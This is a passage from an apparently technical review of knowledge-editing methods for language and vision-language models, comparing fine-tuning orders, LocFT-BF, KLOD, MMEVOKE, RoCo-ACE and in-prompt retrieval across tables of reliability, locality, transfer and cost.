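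They compared the two orders on 1,000 corrections, with a batch size of one in both, so that only the order differed. With a baseline called FT-M, reliability rose from 75.3% to 99.7% on LLaMA-3-8B, from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral-7B, and from 58.7% to 99.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. With AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, it rose from 3.8% to 90.5% on LLaMA-3.

Yang and colleagues also split the 1,000 corrections into five groups to see when the model lost them. These are the success rates on LLaMA-3 at the end of training, in per cent:

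| Training order | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | 51 | 71 | 76 | 86 | 96 |
| Breadth-first | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 97 |

Depth-first training overwrote about half of the earliest corrections. Jiang and colleagues saw the same loss in LLaVA-1.5, so at least some of it may come from the training order rather than from fine-tuning itself.

Changing the training order did not fully protect general ability, which remained well below its original level with FT-M. Larger batches and the choice of which weights to update also helped. Yang and colleagues tried 160 locations in LLaMA-3 and found that almost all gave near-perfect reliability, but side effects varied. They chose one MLP matrix in layer 22. Their full method, LocFT-BF, combines breadth-first training, batches and a chosen location.

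The next comparison used 3,000 corrections and let the models write freely. AlphaEdit is a successor to ROME and MEMIT, and RLEdit a successor to MEND. The results are for LLaMA-3 on the ZsRE dataset:

| Method | Reliability (%) | Reworded questions (%) | General ability (57.3 before) | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 4.2 | 3.5 | Not tested | 14.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 12.3 |
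| RLEdit | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 0.58 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 0.27 |

LocFT-BF also handled 100,000 corrections to the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. It scored 99.8% on reliability and 57.6% on reworded questions, while the model's general ability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

These scores leave out locality, where *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) found a serious problem. After 3,000 edits to LLaMA-3, LocFT-BF preserved 51.2% of unrelated answers on ZsRE and 1.9% on CounterFact. General ability held up on ZsRE but fell from 62.1 to 41.9 on CounterFact, where Yang and colleagues had found almost no loss. A model can apparently keep passing school-type tests while changing most of its answers to a particular set of unrelated questions.

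Jeong and colleagues trace the damage to the usual training loss, which rewards the model for making the new answer ever more probable and places no limit on what happens to other words. Their remedy, KLOD, stops pushing once the answer $a$ reaches a probability of 85%. It also keeps the other words in their original proportions, by penalising changes in

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(a)} \qquad (v \neq a)$$

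Suppose the new answer has a probability of 10% before the edit and two other words have 60% and 30%. If the edit raises the new answer to 85%, the other two should fall to 10% and 5%, which keeps their ratio at two to one. A further penalty covers the words of the question itself. On CounterFact, KLOD raised locality from 1.9% to 44.8%, which means more than half of the unrelated answers still changed. There was no real loss of reliability, but the score on reworded questions fell from 55.8% to 47.4%.

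Breadth-first training also needs all the corrections at once. When a new one arrives, Yang and colleagues would add it to the set and train again, or wait for a small batch. At 0.27 seconds per edit, retraining after each of 3,000 corrections would take about 14 days in total, while retraining after every 100 would take about three and a half hours.

All of this evidence comes from text-only models. The multimodal comparisons, including the recent one by Song and colleagues, leave out LocFT-BF. Song and colleagues use fine-tuning baselines that learn their edits in sequence, and the fine-tuning results in their paper vary widely. After 1,000 VLKEB edits to LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuning preserved 75.4% of unrelated image answers in the result they took from earlier work, but only 7.4% in their own ablation study.

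MMKU-Bench comes closest to a multimodal test of breadth-first training, because its fine-tuning made six passes over the data in batches of 16. The models still lost much of their general ability, so breadth-first training is not enough by itself. But Fu and colleagues trained either all the parameters or LoRA matrices, rather than one chosen matrix as in Yang and colleagues' localised version. Yang and colleagues had already ruled out training all the parameters because it harmed text-only models. It is still unknown whether the localised version would work on a vision-language model, but this would be fairly easy to test.

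### Real facts instead of invented ones

*When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* introduced MMEVOKE, a benchmark of 9,422 real news items and new entities that appeared from 2024 onwards. For each one, models train on a summary of about 96 words with a picture, then answer a short question with a different picture, such as which company makes the car shown.

Fine-tuning did poorly at teaching models the content of news summaries. LLaVA-1.5 answered 4.9% of the questions correctly before training, 18.0% after full fine-tuning and 15.2% after LoRA. The older Qwen-VL-Chat reached only 10.2% and 7.0%. The models often learned the style of the summaries better than their content. According to one summary, the furniture retailer Wayfair was opening its first physical store in Wilmette, Illinois. When the researchers later asked the fine-tuned LLaVA for the same news, its answer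 included the phrase "a summary of the news" but placed the store in London.

Better training material helped. Adding a summary that restated the content in a new way raised the score by 11% in relative terms, and adding another real photograph raised it by 43% for entities. Swapping in synonyms or rotating the picture made the results worse. A model apparently needs to be trained on a new fact in several forms before it can use it, but an edit request usually contains only one.

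The side effects resembled those in MMKU-Bench, although these facts were true. LLaVA's scores on 12 general tests fell by an average of about 26% with either form of fine-tuning. Mixing in old training examples, equal in number to 10% of the new ones, cut the loss to 9.1% for full fine-tuning and 6.8% for LoRA. MoELoRA, which divides the new material among several small LoRA modules, cut it to 8.3%. With two older methods that penalise changes to important weights or outputs, the loss was still about 23%.

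The same paper ran editors on growing numbers of facts. LTE trains a model to use corrections that a retriever places in its prompt. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Edits | Fine-tuning, language backbone | Fine-tuning, vision side | RECIPE | LTE | LiveEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.0 | 31.6 | 32.8 | 62.5 | 41.8 |
| 1,000 | 42.5 | 29.6 | 31.4 | 52.6 | 42.2 |
| 2,000 | 32.9 | 21.1 | 26.7 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
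| 4,000 | 28.1 | 13.5 | 16.5 | 32.9 | 37.0 |

The ranking changed with the number of edits, so a comparison at any single number would not have shown this. Fine-tuning the language backbone beat LiveEdit at 10 edits, tied with it at 1,000 and fell behind after that. LTE led until somewhere between 2,000 and 4,000 edits. LiveEdit's scores were never impressive, but they fell only five points over the whole range.

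Newer training methods can avoid most of the forgetting. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RoCo-ACE*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B on MMEVOKE's facts and averaged six tests of other abilities:

| Method | New facts (%) | Other abilities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 57.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.1 | 31.8 |
| LoRA | 18.6 | 45.2 |
| KORE | 25.2 | 47.0 |
| Self-distillation | 20.9 | 55.1 |

KORE rewrites the training material in richer forms and restricts which directions the weights can move in. In self-distillation, the model writes its own answer $y$ to a question $x$ about an image $m$. A slowly updated copy of the model then reads that answer with the correct reference $a$ in its prompt, and training moves the model's word probabilities $p$ towards the copy's probabilities $q$:

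$$L = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(q(\cdot \mid x, m, a, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, m, y_{<t})\right)$$

The model learned slightly more this way than from supervised fine-tuning and lost 2 points on other abilities instead of 25. It never has to imitate the reference's wording, which may be why it keeps its usual way of answering. However, it learns little about facts missing from its own answer. Hong and colleagues' method, RoCo-ACE, therefore adds ordinary training on the names, dates and numbers that the model left out, and gives extra weight to words that the reference makes more likely. With RoCo-ACE, the model learned more new facts than with any other method they tested, and its other abilities stayed close to their original level. But they didn't test any editors, and the gains in new facts were small for every method in the table.

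### Putting the fact in the prompt

Fu and colleagues got the best result in MMKU-Bench without training, by putting the correct text in the prompt. InternVL then gave the updated answer 67.0% of the time, almost twice as often as after full fine-tuning. This method leaves the weights unchanged, so the model keeps its other abilities. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* also found that models drew inferences better with IKE than after fine-tuning.

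The 67% result depends on already having the right text. On MMEVOKE, LLaVA answered 56.1% of questions correctly with the right text in the prompt, but 40.7% when the best retriever had to find it. A retriever that used only words reached 37.3% on news and 9.5% on entities, while one that used only pictures reached 19.3% and 31.8%. A question about a news event usually contains words to search for, but a question about an entity may refer only to "the car in the image". The best retriever used both words and pictures, and did about equally well on news and entities.

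Retrieval can reduce accuracy much less when there are few corrections to choose from. In *ReasonEdit*, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 92% of questions correctly on new images when the prompt contained the right answer. The paper's editor, which has to retrieve its stored answers, reached 88%.

A model may also rely too much on the supplied text. Jiang and colleagues asked models about current facts and supplied an outdated passage. Qwen2-VL-7B gave the outdated answer 77.2% of the time with the passage, compared with 12.2% without it. GPT-4.1 did so only 10.6% of the time with the passage. An outdated entry in the store can therefore be as harmful to a small model as a bad edit, though the entry is much easier to delete.

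### How the number of corrections changes the result

For a single correction, fine-tuning can be hard to beat if the test doesn't check unrelated answers. When Jiang and colleagues averaged results over original and reworded questions and over original and new pictures, fine-tuning LLaVA's last language layer scored well above IKE, MEND and SERAC. The ranking often changes with more corrections. In medical tests by Zhu and colleagues, LoRA led after one edit, but BalancEdit led after 200.

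These comparisons tested corrections to facts, not to general faults such as object hallucination. In one direct test of a general change, in text-only models, ProFS reduced toxic language more than DPO did, but this result is weak evidence of which method would correct facts better.

The table below shows the main results. Models, data and scoring differ between rows, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

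| Corrections | Corrections learned | Retention | Transfer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Jiang and colleagues) | Last-layer fine-tuning 97.2%, IKE 76.0%, MEND 62.7% | Not tested | Included in the scores | MEND needs training beforehand; IKE lengthens the prompt |
| 1,000 (Song and colleagues) | ROSE 95.2%, LiveEdit 92.2%, sequential fine-tuning 68.1% | Unrelated image answers kept: 88.4%, 100%, 75.4% | New pictures: 84.5%, 82.8%, 67.0% | ROSE takes 1.3 to 1.7 seconds per edit |
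| 3,000, text only (Yang and colleagues) | LocFT-BF 99.0%, RLEdit 66.7% | General ability almost unchanged with both; Jeong and colleagues found 51.2% locality for LocFT-BF | Reworded questions: 75.8%, 59.4% | 0.27 and 0.58 seconds per edit; LocFT-BF retrains when corrections arrive later |
| 4,000 (MMEVOKE) | LiveEdit 37.0%, LTE 32.9%, backbone fine-tuning 28.1% | Not tested for these runs | Not reported separately | LTE needs training beforehand and a retriever |
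| About 13,500 (Fu and colleagues) | Full fine-tuning 35.2%, WISE 6.1%, on new pictures and wordings | MME falls from 1,688 to 499 and to 1,673 | Text-only questions: 19.8%, 4.4% | Fine-tuning makes six passes over the data |
| The same facts, in the prompt (Fu and colleagues) | 67.0% | Weights unchanged | Not tested on text-only questions | A search and a longer prompt for every question |
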